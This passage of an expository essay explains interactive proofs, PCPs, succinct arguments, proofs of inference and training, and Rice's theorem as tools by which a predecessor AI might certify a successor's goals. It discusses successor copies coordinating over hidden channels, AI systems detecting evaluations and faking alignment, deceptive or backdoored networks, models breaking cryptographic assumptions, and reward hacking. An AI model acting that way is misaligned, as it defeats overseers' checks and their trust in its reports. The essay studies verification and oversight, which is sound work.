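| 1 | 2X + 1 | 3X + 1 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| 2 | 4X² − 13X + 10 | −X² − 3X + 10 | 3 | 7 | −8 |
| 3 | 14 − 21X | 14 − 36X | 10 | 6 | 58 |

The cheating prover passes the test in every round. In round 2, for example, its polynomial takes the values 10 and 6, which add up to the required 16. But to keep passing, the prover has to follow each false claim with another. In the last step, the verifier computes g(5, 3, 10) = 6, sees that the prover has committed to 58, and rejects.

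The cheat escapes only if a random number happens to fall where its polynomial and the true one agree. The false claim then turns into a true one, and the prover can answer honestly from there on. In round 1 this happens if the verifier draws 0, because 2X + 1 and 3X + 1 are both 1 there. As Lund and colleagues stress, two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points. The verifier knows the degree to expect in each round, and it rejects anything higher. The variable x₁ appears in one clause, so the first polynomial has degree at most 1. The second has degree at most 2, because x₂ appears in both clauses, and the third has degree at most 1. The chance that the cheat ever gets lucky is therefore at most

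1/101 + 2/101 + 1/101 = 4/101,

or just under 4%. The best possible cheat achieves about 3.91%, slightly less than the bound, because the bound counts twice the cases in which more than one draw is lucky.

A larger prime makes the error negligible. For the formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, the verifier can use the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, which has 39 digits. The degrees over all 100 rounds add up to at most 3 × 430 = 1,290, so a cheating prover succeeds with probability below 10⁻³⁵. The prover sends at most 1,390 coefficients, about 22 kilobytes. A laptop could check the conversation in an instant, even though the claim is that every one of 10³⁰ assignments fails.

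Unlike the graph protocol, sum-check needs no secrets. The verifier can announce each random number as soon as it draws it, provided the prover has already sent that round's polynomial. If the cheat had known in advance that the first number would be 5, it could have sent 58X + 24. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 5 modulo 101, and the value at 5 is 11, the true one, so the cheat could have answered honestly from then on and passed every check. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that any interactive proof can be converted into one where the verifier reveals its coin flips. The flips still have to be unpredictable. If a predecessor took its random numbers from software that its successor had written or could predict, it would lose the soundness guarantee without noticing.

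### The verifier's own evaluation

Every test before the last step only compares one of the prover's statements with another, so a prover that invents consistent statements can pass all of them, as the cheat did. Only the last step compares the prover's statements with the formula, and the verifier has to do that step without help.

To do so, the verifier needs the formula written out. Computing g(5, 3, 10) took one multiplication for each "and" and "or", about as much work as checking a single assignment, but the verifier had to know which variables appear in which clause. Suppose it had only an oracle that answers "acceptable" or "unacceptable" for any assignment of zeros and ones. It could ask about (1, 0, 1), but not about (5, 3, 10), which is not such an assignment. A human judge would be in the same position. This is closely connected to a limitation Fortnow mentions in Computational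 Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The proof of the main theorem about interactive proofs does not relativise, meaning that it can fail when all parties may query an oracle.

### Who wins under perfect play

Before 1989, theorists generally believed that interactive proofs could do little more than written certificates. Babai describes how a few weeks of results overturned that view. On November 27, 1989, Noam Nisan e-mailed a few friends that the permanent had an interactive proof with several provers. On December 13, Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan announced a one-prover version. Perhaps a dozen or more people then raced to find the limit of the method, and on December 26 Adi Shamir announced the answer, later published as *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992).

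PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. It contains all of NP, because a computer can try one certificate after another and reuse the same memory. It also contains the problem of deciding who wins certain board games under perfect play. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on an n×n board, so a game lasts at most n² moves. A computer can find the winner from any given position by following one line of play to the end, erasing it and trying the next. It stores only one line at a time, but the number of lines is enormous.

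Shamir's theorem implies that a strong enough prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier that White wins under perfect play, with a negligible chance of error. The prover does not have to write out a winning strategy, which would need a reply to every sequence of moves by the opponent. Beating the verifier many times would not be enough, since it would show only that the prover is the better player. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *IP = PSPACE*, find it surprising that a verifier who asks random questions is as powerful in this setting as a clever opponent.

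Shamir's proof extends sum-check to statements such as "White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has a move...". "There is a move" becomes a sum, as before, and "for every reply" becomes a product. Each product can double the degree of the polynomial, so after 50 replies the degree could reach 2⁵⁰, and the prover's messages would be too long to read. Shamir avoided this by repeatedly renaming the variables, so that no variable passes through more than two products.

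No problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof with one prover and a polynomial-time verifier, because a computer with polynomial memory can try every possible coin toss and answer and calculate the best prover's chance of success. The advantage over written certificates is partly conjecture, because nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP.

### Two provers in separate rooms

With two provers, the verifier can question each separately and compare their answers, as police do with suspects. In an example from Ji and colleagues, two provers claim that the dots of a graph can be split into two teams so that at least 90% of the lines run between the teams. The verifier knows in advance that the best split puts either at least 90% or at most 60% of the lines between the teams. It picks a line at random. For each prover, it then picks one end of that line at random and asks which team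 that dot is on. If both provers were asked about the same dot, their answers must match. If they were asked about different dots, their answers must differ. Honest provers pass at least 95% of the time and dishonest provers at most 90%, and the verifier can widen this gap by repeating the test.

A single prover who saw both questions could pass every time without any split in mind, by giving the same answer when the dots are the same and different answers otherwise. Separated provers can't do this because each sees only one dot, so each has to answer as if from a fixed table of answers.

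This split would also work as an ordinary certificate, but the same idea works for tables far too long to write down. A short program can describe a graph with 2¹⁰⁰ dots by computing whether any two given dots have a line between them. The claim that three colours are enough to give neighbouring dots different colours then has an exponentially long certificate. The class of problems with such certificates, which take exponential time to check, is NEXP. In January 1990 Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that two provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any claim in NEXP. In their protocol, the verifier asks one prover nearly all of its questions, then repeats one of them, chosen at random, to the other. If the first prover adapts its answers to earlier questions, it risks a mismatch. NEXP is provably larger than NP, so this advantage over written certificates does not rest on a conjecture.

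Thirty years later, Ji and colleagues determined what happens when the provers share quantum entanglement, a link that correlates measurements on separate particles but cannot carry messages. Entanglement gives cheating provers new ways to coordinate, but it also lets the verifier set harder tests, and overall the verifier can check far more. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) explains that, as a consequence, a procedure with a time limit can certify that a program halts, however long the program runs. Lin (2025), in *MIPco = coRE*, added a counterpart for programs that never halt, using a more general mathematical model of entanglement.

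| Theorem | What it assumes about the provers | What a polynomial-time verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| IP = PSPACE | One prover that cannot predict the verifier's random choices | Any claim that a computer could settle with polynomial memory |
| MIP = NEXP | Two provers that may plan together beforehand but cannot communicate during questioning, and share no entanglement | Any claim with an exponentially long certificate |
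| MIP∗ = RE | The same, except that the provers may share entanglement in the standard model | That a program halts, however long it takes |
| MIPco = coRE | The same, except that the entanglement follows the more general model | That a program never halts |

The provers have unlimited computing power in every row. The verifier's reach grows because of assumptions about how the provers can coordinate, which the verifier cannot test by asking more questions. Two copies of a successor could agree on a joint strategy in advance without breaking the rules of the last three rows. But if they had a hidden channel during the questioning, the guarantee would no longer hold, so the developers would have to keep the copies separated themselves.

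### What the honest prover has to compute

Soundness holds no matter how powerful the prover is, but completeness guarantees only that some prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. That prover may need to be far more powerful than any successor.

Suppose a formula with 100 variables is unsatisfiable. A prover that knows this also knows that the first polynomial is 0 at both X = 0 and X = 1. But the verifier will ask about a random point such as 5, where the value depends on all 2⁹⁹ settings of the other 99 variables, far too many to add up one by one. Faster methods exist for many formulas, but the prover still has to do more than discover that the formula has no solution. Babai reports that the ability to count solutions is enough for an honest prover, and in 1990 he listed as an open question whether considerably less would be enough. A successor could therefore know that a claim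 is true, for reasons too long to write down, and still be unable to answer the predecessor's questions.

In the protocol for the permanent, an honest prover needs only the ability to compute permanents. Lund and colleagues used this to build a checker for any program that supposedly computes them. The checker runs the protocol with the program as the prover. With high probability, it either confirms the program's answer or finds that the program makes mistakes. Computing permanents is hard, though. According to Computational Complexity, Anthropic's November proof shows that computing an n×n permanent takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some fixed c > 0. Real computers can use other operations, so this does not rule out a fast prover, but nobody knows how to build one.

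Entangled provers face even more extreme demands. Lin explains that to convince the verifier that a program halts, they may need an amount of entanglement that grows with the program's running time. For a program that runs for 10¹⁰⁰ steps, the theorem describes provers that nobody could build. Theorists have since designed protocols for provers with limited power, but these cover a smaller range of claims.

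### Claims that are already formal

All of these theorems start from a statement already written in mathematical form, such as a formula, a position in Hex or the text of a program. Some claims about AI systems can be written this way. One example is the claim that a neural network with fixed weights and random sampling switched off never gives one particular sentence as its reply to a prompt of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this claim covers 10¹⁰⁰ prompts, and it has the same form as "no assignment works". If it is true, a powerful enough prover could convince a predecessor of it without the predecessor having to check every prompt.

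But suppose the claim is that no prompt makes the network propose a plan its developers would reject on reflection. Nobody can write that condition as a formula, so the predecessor has no polynomial to evaluate in the last step.

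## Spot-checking proofs and delegating computation

Suppose a successor writes a trillion-symbol formal proof of some claim about itself. The predecessor can check any single step but may not have time to check them all. If it checks only a random sample, it can easily miss an error, and one false step can invalidate the proof. In the formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, a bad assignment might violate only one clause, and a verifier that tested 40 clauses at random would find that clause about 9% of the time.

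The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved in 1992, shows that a prover can rewrite the proof so that a few random reads are enough. PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof". According to the theorem, a decision problem is in NP exactly when it has a verifier of the following kind, where n is the length of the input and c and q are fixed numbers:

- The verifier runs in polynomial time, tosses at most c·log n coins and reads at most q bits of the proof.
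- If the true answer is yes, some proof makes it accept with probability 1.
- If the true answer is no, then for every proof, it accepts with probability at most 1/2.

The verifier still reads the whole input and samples only the proof. It tosses so few coins that, across all possible outcomes, it can look at only polynomially many places in the proof, so the proof needs only polynomial length. If the verifier repeats the check 40 times with fresh coins, it accepts a false claim with probability at most (1/2)⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹². In total it reads 40q bits of the proof, however long the proof is.

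### How one error spreads

A simple but very wasteful version of the method shows where the 1/2 comes from. The verifier turns each clause into an expression that equals 1 if the assignment violates the clause and 0 otherwise. For (a or not-b or c), the expression is (1 − a)·b·(1 − c). The verifier tosses a coin for each of the 430 expressions to decide whether to include it, adds up the included ones, and checks only whether the total is even or odd. If the assignment satisfies every clause, the total is 0, which is even. If it violates any clause, the total is odd with probability exactly 1/2, because however the other coins land, the coin for that clause determines whether the total is even or odd.

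The verifier would have to read as much as before to compute the total from the assignment, so the prover supplies the answers in advance. When multiplied out, every total is a sum of products of at most three of the assignment's values, plus a constant the verifier knows. The proof is a table that lists whether each possible sum of such products is even or odd. The verifier works out which sum its coin flips have produced and looks it up in the table.

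A cheating prover could fill the table with entries that match no assignment. To catch this, the verifier picks two sums at random and checks that their entries add up to the entry for the two combined. If every table that adds up properly differs from the prover's in at least 10% of entries, the prover's table fails this test at least 10% of the time. A similar test checks that the entries for products match the entries for single values. A few wrong entries could still escape these tests, so the verifier never directly reads the entry it needs. It adds a random sum to the one it needs, reads the entries for the result and for the random sum, and subtracts the second from the first.

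For 100 variables, this table would have 2¹⁶⁶⁷⁵⁰ entries. Arora and his colleagues kept the proof short by encoding most of it with polynomials. For example, the numbers 0, 0, 0, 0 can be treated as the values of a polynomial of degree at most 3 at the points 0, 1, 2 and 3, and encoded as the list of its values at all 101 points modulo 101. Changing the last number to 1 changes 98 of the 101 values, because two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three points. Reading one value at random therefore distinguishes the two lists 97% of the time. The full construction encodes a whole certificate with polynomials in several variables, and uses wasteful tables like the one above only for the tiny remaining checks.

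This kind of rewriting works only on a proof that a program could have checked in full, so it can't help a verifier check an essay arguing that the successor means well.

The proof also has to stay the same while the verifier reads it. If the prover answers requests one at a time, it can make up each answer to fit the earlier ones. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) point out in *Delegating Computation* that the verifier must either hold the whole proof or have a guarantee, difficult to get over a network, that the prover can't change it after the first request.

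### Delegating a computation layer by layer

"Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles", by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, shows how to check the result of a computation without a stored proof. In earlier interactive proofs, the honest prover needed more than polynomial time even for claims about easy problems. In theirs, the honest prover does an amount of work polynomial in the size of the computation, and the verifier does far less.

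The method treats the computation as a circuit, a network of gates arranged in layers from the inputs to the output. Each gate adds or multiplies two numbers modulo a large prime. For example, a small circuit could multiply 3 by 5 and 2 by 7 in one layer, then add the products in the next to get 29. The verifier starts with the claimed output and works backwards, using the sum-check protocol at each layer to replace a claim about that layer with a claim about the layer before it.

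1. The prover claims 29 and sends 15 − X, whose values at 0 and 1 are the two products. The verifier checks that 15 + 14 = 29 and draws a random number, 4. The claim is now that this polynomial really does equal 11 at 4.
2. The value at 4 is a weighted sum of the two products: −3·15 + 4·14 = 11. The weights are the values of 7X − 3 at 0 and 1. The left-hand inputs, 3 and 2, are the values of 3 − X, and the right-hand inputs, 5 and 7, are the values of 5 + 2X. The prover multiplies these three polynomials together and sends −14X³ + 13X² + 102X − 45. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are −45 and 56, add up to 11.
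3. The verifier draws 2, where the prover's polynomial equals 99. From the inputs it works out that the three factors are 11, 1 and 9 there. Their product is 99, so it accepts.

In a deeper circuit, the 1 and the 9 would be the prover's claims about another layer of gates, and a short exchange would merge the two claims into one before the next round. A prover that lies about the output has to lie about each layer in turn, unless a random draw happens to leave it with a true claim, until it reaches the inputs, which the verifier knows and can check.

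Let S be the number of gates, d the number of layers and n the length of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues prove these bounds:

| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Honest prover's time | polynomial in S |
| Verifier's time | n times a polynomial in d and log S |
| Length of the conversation | d times a polynomial in log S |
| Chance of accepting a false claim | at most 1/2 per run, however powerful the prover |

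When the circuit has polynomial size and its depth is at most a power of log n, the verifier needs only slightly more time than it takes to read the input. In a common later version of the protocol, a regular circuit with 100 layers of a billion gates takes about 6,000 rounds, and the prover sends roughly 20,000 numbers in total.

The savings depend on the circuit being shallow. A neural network is shallow for its size. A language model writes its tokens one after another, but once the prover has supplied the full reply, a single pass through the network can check all of them at once. Training is much less suitable because each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so the depth grows with the number of steps.

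The verifier also has to know how the gates connect without reading the whole circuit, which is possible if a short program can describe the wiring. For an irregular circuit, Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier process the wiring in advance, which takes about as long as running the circuit. The verifier keeps a short summary that it can use for only one proof, because reusing it would compromise soundness. A network's wiring is regular, but its weights count as part of the input. Running a network on one token takes about two operations per weight, so a verifier that has to read every weight saves little computation unless the text is long.

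### Succinct arguments

Joe Kilian showed in 1992 how a verifier can, without storing a long proof, prevent the prover from changing it. His method uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, such as 256 bits.

1. The prover writes out a probabilistically checkable proof and cuts it into blocks. It hashes the blocks, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until it has a single hash, which it sends to the verifier.
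2. The verifier picks random places to read.
3. The prover sends the blocks at those places, along with the neighbouring hashes that the verifier needs to recompute the final one.
4. The verifier checks that the hashes match and runs the usual test on the blocks.

For a proof with 2⁴⁰ blocks, each block the verifier reads comes with 40 hashes, totaling 1,280 bytes. The method works for any claim in NP, including claims about deep computations.

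There are more possible proofs than hashes, so different proofs with the same hash must exist. The method relies on nobody being able to find these collisions, because a prover that could find them could prepare several answers for the same place and decide which to reveal after seeing the question. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish statistical soundness, which holds against provers with unlimited computing power, from computational soundness, which holds only against provers that run in polynomial time and assumes that none of them can break the cryptography. The layer-by-layer protocol is statistically sound. Cryptographers call a protocol that is only computationally sound an argument instead of a proof.

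Silvio Micali removed the need for the prover and verifier to interact. In his version, the prover hashes its own message and uses the result in place of the verifier's random choices. This produces a written certificate that anyone can check later. His analysis treats the hash function as perfectly random, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that later work cast serious doubt on whether any real function can stand in for a perfectly random one in general.

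Without a verifier asking the questions, a cheat can also retry in private. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, a computer that makes a billion attempts a second will probably succeed within half an hour. According to *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ is good enough when the verifier watches each attempt, but because of private retries, Flock, a fast system from 2026, by default makes a cheat do about 2¹²⁸ units of work per round.

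Modern descendants of these methods are called SNARKs, short for "succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". Blockchains use them widely. Some rely only on hash functions, and others on the difficulty of problems such as the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, which is the number of times a point on a certain kind of curve has been added to itself. Many of the schemes that cover all of NP also rely on non-falsifiable assumptions. Someone who breaks a hash function can show two inputs that produce the same output, but no comparable test would expose a break in a non-falsifiable assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues cite results by Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs that make such assumptions hard to avoid.

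### The prover most likely to break the assumption

The evidence for a cryptographic assumption is usually that many capable people have tried to solve a problem and failed. This is weak evidence that a later AI system, better at mathematics than all of them, would also fail.

AI models have overturned several such assumptions in 2026. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic announced in July that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a hidden symmetry in the scheme after some 60 hours of mostly independent work. On the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from the US government's standards process.

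In October, Eike Kiltz and colleagues used the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to derive an algorithm for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms that takes less than exponential time. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, but said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. Both companies said they would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

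Many of the year's other results have had little practical effect so far. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, writes in *What AI math is like* (2026) that most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms are too slow to matter at any practical size. None of the attacks described above finds collisions in a standard hash function, although the December statement does not specify what the undisclosed attacks do. Hash functions also have less mathematical structure to exploit than HAWK or elliptic curves, so a hash-based argument is probably the safer choice.

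Still, a predecessor could not detect if its successor had broken the assumption, because a forged certificate passes the same checks as a genuine one. A protocol that is sound against every prover would be safer. Such a protocol exists for shallow computations, and a verifier that controls the prover's machine can sometimes reset the prover between questions instead of relying on the hash function.

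### Proofs of inference and training

Researchers have applied succinct arguments to neural networks. A developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short string that serves the same purpose as Kilian's final hash. For each reply, the developer can then prove that a network whose weights match the commitment produces that reply to the given prompt. The verifier doesn't need to see the weights or rerun the model. Because the proofs use whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime, they usually apply to a rounded version of the network.

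These proofs require a lot of computation, most of it by the prover. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, and the proof was under 200 kilobytes. At that rate, an agent that called such a model 10,000 times during a project would need more than three months of proving. General-purpose proof systems are also still far slower than ordinary computation. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* measured that Flock took 19.8 seconds on one processor core to prove about a million steps of the BLAKE3 hash function. Those steps cover 64 megabytes of data, which an ordinary program can hash in well under a second.

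Proofs of training cover much smaller models. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step, on 16 images, for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take nearly three years, and frontier language models are many thousands of times larger. The final proof took 130 milliseconds to check, however many steps the training had.

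If the computational overhead fell far enough, a predecessor could use proofs of inference to check that the model had not been swapped. A proof of training could show that the successor's weights came from a particular program, dataset and set of random numbers, with no secret extra round of training. But neither proof would show whether the output or the model is good. If the dataset taught the successor to deceive, a valid proof of training would confirm only that the successor had learned from that dataset. The proof would also be valid in Leike's example of a backdoor planted through the random numbers, because the computation would have run as specified.

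### Models that prove their own answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to prove that its answer is right, which a proof of inference doesn't show. A person writes a verifier for one task and proves that it is sound. The model then learns to give an answer with a proof that this verifier accepts.

Soundness is a property of the verifier, so it holds however the model is trained. The model learns completeness, but only on average. Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the probability that the verifier accepts, over typical inputs and the model's own randomness. If this probability is β and the verifier's soundness error is s, the model gives the right answer with probability at least β − s.

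Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In Transcript Learning, the model imitates records of conversations that ended with the verifier accepting. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), the model produces its own answers and proofs, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. RLVF needs no examples, but the model must already succeed sometimes, because it learns only from accepted attempts. Amit and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions that real neural networks don't satisfy, Transcript Learning reaches any target level of verifiability. They leave the corresponding question for RLVF open.

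The experiment uses greatest common divisors. For 1,071 and 462, the answer is 21, and the proof is the pair of numbers −3 and 7, because −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. The verifier checks this sum and that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. A wrong answer has no valid proof, so s is zero.

The researchers trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

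| Training | Right answer | Right answer with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model in the second row often gave the correct answer without a valid proof, so a conservative checker would have rejected more than a third of its answers even though they were right. RLVF helped but took four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for Transcript Learning. The best model wrote out the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the divisor, before giving its proof. It also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than its training examples had shown, so it had learned more than how to carry out those steps.

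Each model in the experiment handles one task with one hand-written verifier, and Amit and colleagues leave a general model that can satisfy many verifiers to future work. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train the verifier along with the prover instead of writing it by hand, which extends the idea to tasks that nobody can specify exactly. But a learned verifier doesn't come with a proof that it will reject every false claim.

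RLVF has had the most influence. Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of RLVF. In practice, the reward often comes from a weaker check than a proof verifier, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. A model trained with the verifier for common divisors can raise its acceptance rate only by proving more true answers. If some wrong programs pass the tests, the same training also makes those programs more likely.

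## Goals as claims about everything a system might do

A verifier for a successor's goals needs a definition of those goals as exact as the one for greatest common divisors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. In its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer says the minimum definition would be a well-defined mathematical function that scores how good a model's outputs, or states of the world, are. The function could be far too slow to run. Winer calls this work the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

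*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives several reasons why such a function is hard to write. People disagree about what an AI should aim for, it is hard to find out what they want or what an action will cause, and their values change over time, partly because of AI. In one example, an AI helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds. The work looks harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on nearly the same binding. Whether the help was acceptable then depends on a fact that nobody knew at the time.

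### Four candidate specifications

Suppose someone had the scoring function anyway, along with a threshold that separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. "The successor has the intended goals" could still mean at least four things:

| Specification | What a certificate would have to show |
|---|---|
| Good behaviour on tested inputs | The successor's response to each input on a list, and that each response is acceptable |
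| Good behaviour on all inputs | That no possible input leads to an unacceptable response |
| Good behaviour on the inputs that will actually occur | That the chance of an unacceptable response in use is below some limit |
| An internal representation of the right aim | Where the network represents its aim, that this representation controls its choices, and that the aim is the intended one |

Good behaviour on tested inputs is easy to certify, but tests cover almost none of the inputs a system might receive. If a million random tests turn up no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. A model that answers a billion requests a day could then still fail about 3,000 times a day. Even this estimate assumes that later inputs resemble the tests and that the successor behaves the same way when it can detect that it is not being tested. Paul Christiano,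 ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that AI systems can already detect when people are evaluating them. He argues that an AI that simply wanted wide deployment would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation.

A claim about all inputs leaves no case untested, but a single bad reply to a page of gibberish makes it false. A useful and well-meaning successor may well give such a reply to at least one of 10¹⁰⁰ prompts. The claim also applies to each response separately. In the comments on ARC's post *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one reader suspected that no single output would be catastrophic on its own, even if a catastrophe followed. A specification could treat a deployment's whole history as one input, but the certificate would then have to cover how the rest of the world reacts.

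Developers care most about the inputs that will actually occur, but nobody can write down their distribution. Winer thinks it is acceptable to learn about it from samples, because nothing has shaped the inputs to fool people, as training may have shaped the model. This seems right for estimating how often users ask for homework help or relationship advice, but less convincing for a successor whose own actions affect what it reads next. For example, credible evidence that nobody can switch the successor off might never appear in testing but become common afterwards.

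An internal representation of the right aim would be the most informative thing to certify, because one aim could explain behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. But no one has defined precisely what it means for a network to represent an aim. Finding a harmless-looking component would not be enough either. Winer points out that deception in a network would lie in how its parts interact, so the certificate would have to rule out other parts that override the good aim. The certificate would also miss honest mistakes. For example, an aligned AI might fail to align the AI systems it builds, which matters a great deal for a chain of successors. ARC accepts this possibility in a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by its former researcher David Matolcsi.

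### What Rice's theorem rules out

A property can be precisely defined and still have no general method for checking it. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

The proof extends the halting argument. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, explains it with a gatekeeper who must decide whether a program may run. The only rule is that the program must never open a safe. For any program M, one can write a new program that runs M privately and opens the safe if M stops. The new program obeys the rule exactly when M runs forever. A gatekeeper who judged every program correctly could therefore decide which programs halt, which is impossible. Another program in the paper searches for an even number above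 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Certifying that program would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote.

The theorem has three limits that matter here:

- It is about behaviour. A checker can easily decide facts about a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop.
- It is about a single algorithm that must be right for every program. A particular program may have a short proof of safety, and a whole restricted family of programs may have one proof that covers them all.
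- It needs computations with no fixed limit on their length. A network with fixed weights and a maximum prompt length has finitely many inputs, so in principle someone could try them all.

A time limit helps little in practice. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit makes every rule decidable, but that any checker that is always right must take nearly the whole limit to check some programs. An agent that can save files and keep working indefinitely may have no such limit.

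Pérez-Acle also separates rules by what a finite record can establish. A recording can prove that a program opened the safe, but no recording can prove that a program never will. For a duty such as "answer every customer eventually", a finite record generally can't prove either compliance or violation, because a customer who has waited a year might still get an answer tomorrow, and answering one customer doesn't show that the next will be answered. "The successor eventually reports every flaw it finds" has the same problem. Adding a deadline, such as one hour, would at least let a record prove a violation.

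In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from adversarial cases rather than typical ones. This helps with ordinary software, but a verifier that must be sound against a deceptive successor cannot rely on the case being typical.

### Building only from checkable parts

Several recent papers apply Rice's theorem to alignment. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose that developers instead build systems only from a finite set of operations that have been proved to be aligned, and require that each system always stop after finitely many steps.

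This is conservative checking applied to design, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out. The hard part is finding a property that still holds when parts are combined. If two pieces of code each stay inside their own memory, then running one after the other does too. But a tool that reads private files and a tool that sends e-mail may each be harmless alone, yet together they can leak the files. Neural networks are an extreme case, because they consist almost entirely of additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations, each of them harmless, and a deceptive network uses the same operations as an honest one. Requiring that a program eventually stop removes one source of undecidability, but the program can do a lot of damage before then.

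Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that checking one finite system does not show what it will become if it rewrites itself. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification, and concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can remain certified.

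That conclusion is too broad for restricted designs. Suppose a system may rewrite everything except a fixed outer filter that deletes one forbidden command from its output. The system will never output that command, however much the rest of it changes. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such methods and considers each a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. The sacrifice may be worthwhile for a predecessor, but blocking one command falls far short of certifying that a system's goals are good.

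George Necula and Peter Lee worked out the best model for such designs in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. It lets a computer run a program from a stranger without trusting the stranger:

1. The host publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may read only the memory assigned to it.
2. The supplier sends the program with notes stating what is always true at certain points in each loop.
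3. The host mechanically derives a logical formula from the program and the notes. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. The supplier sends a proof of the formula, and the host checks it with a small, simple program.

A program that adds up a list of n numbers, in positions 0 to n − 1, starts by setting i to 0. As long as i is less than n, it reads the number in position i and increases i by 1. The supplier's note is that i is always between 0 and n. This is true at the start. The program reads a number only when i is less than n, so the position exists, and adding 1 to i then leaves it at most n. This argument covers every list of every length, which testing could never do.

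If someone tampers with the program, the host derives a different formula. Either the proof no longer fits and the host refuses to run the program, or the proof still works and the changed program is also safe, so the supplier's honesty doesn't matter. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the host never has to find a proof and rejects programs that arrive without one.

But the host's check establishes only that the program obeys the policy, so a program that computed the wrong total would still pass. Suppliers can write the notes because the reason each loop is safe is available to them or their compilers. Training produces no such notes, so someone who wanted to send a successor with its proof would have to discover, after training, facts about billions of weights that hold on every input.

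### One bad input

Researchers in neural-network verification try to prove narrower claims of this kind. They choose a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and ask whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. The allowed inputs might be all the images that differ from a particular photograph by at most 1% in each pixel, and the forbidden outputs might be every label except "stop sign".

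In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input makes a network of ReLU neurons produce a forbidden output. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged. An input that produces the forbidden output is the certificate, because anyone can run the network on it and check the result.

One way to see the difficulty is to turn a logical formula into a network. The formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses needs 100 inputs between 0 and 1 and about 530 neurons. For the clause (a or not-b or c), one neuron computes

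ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c).

When the inputs are zeros and ones, this equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network also has to penalize values in between, such as 0.5, so for each variable x it computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. It adds the clause values and these distances, and the total is 0 exactly when the input is a satisfying assignment.

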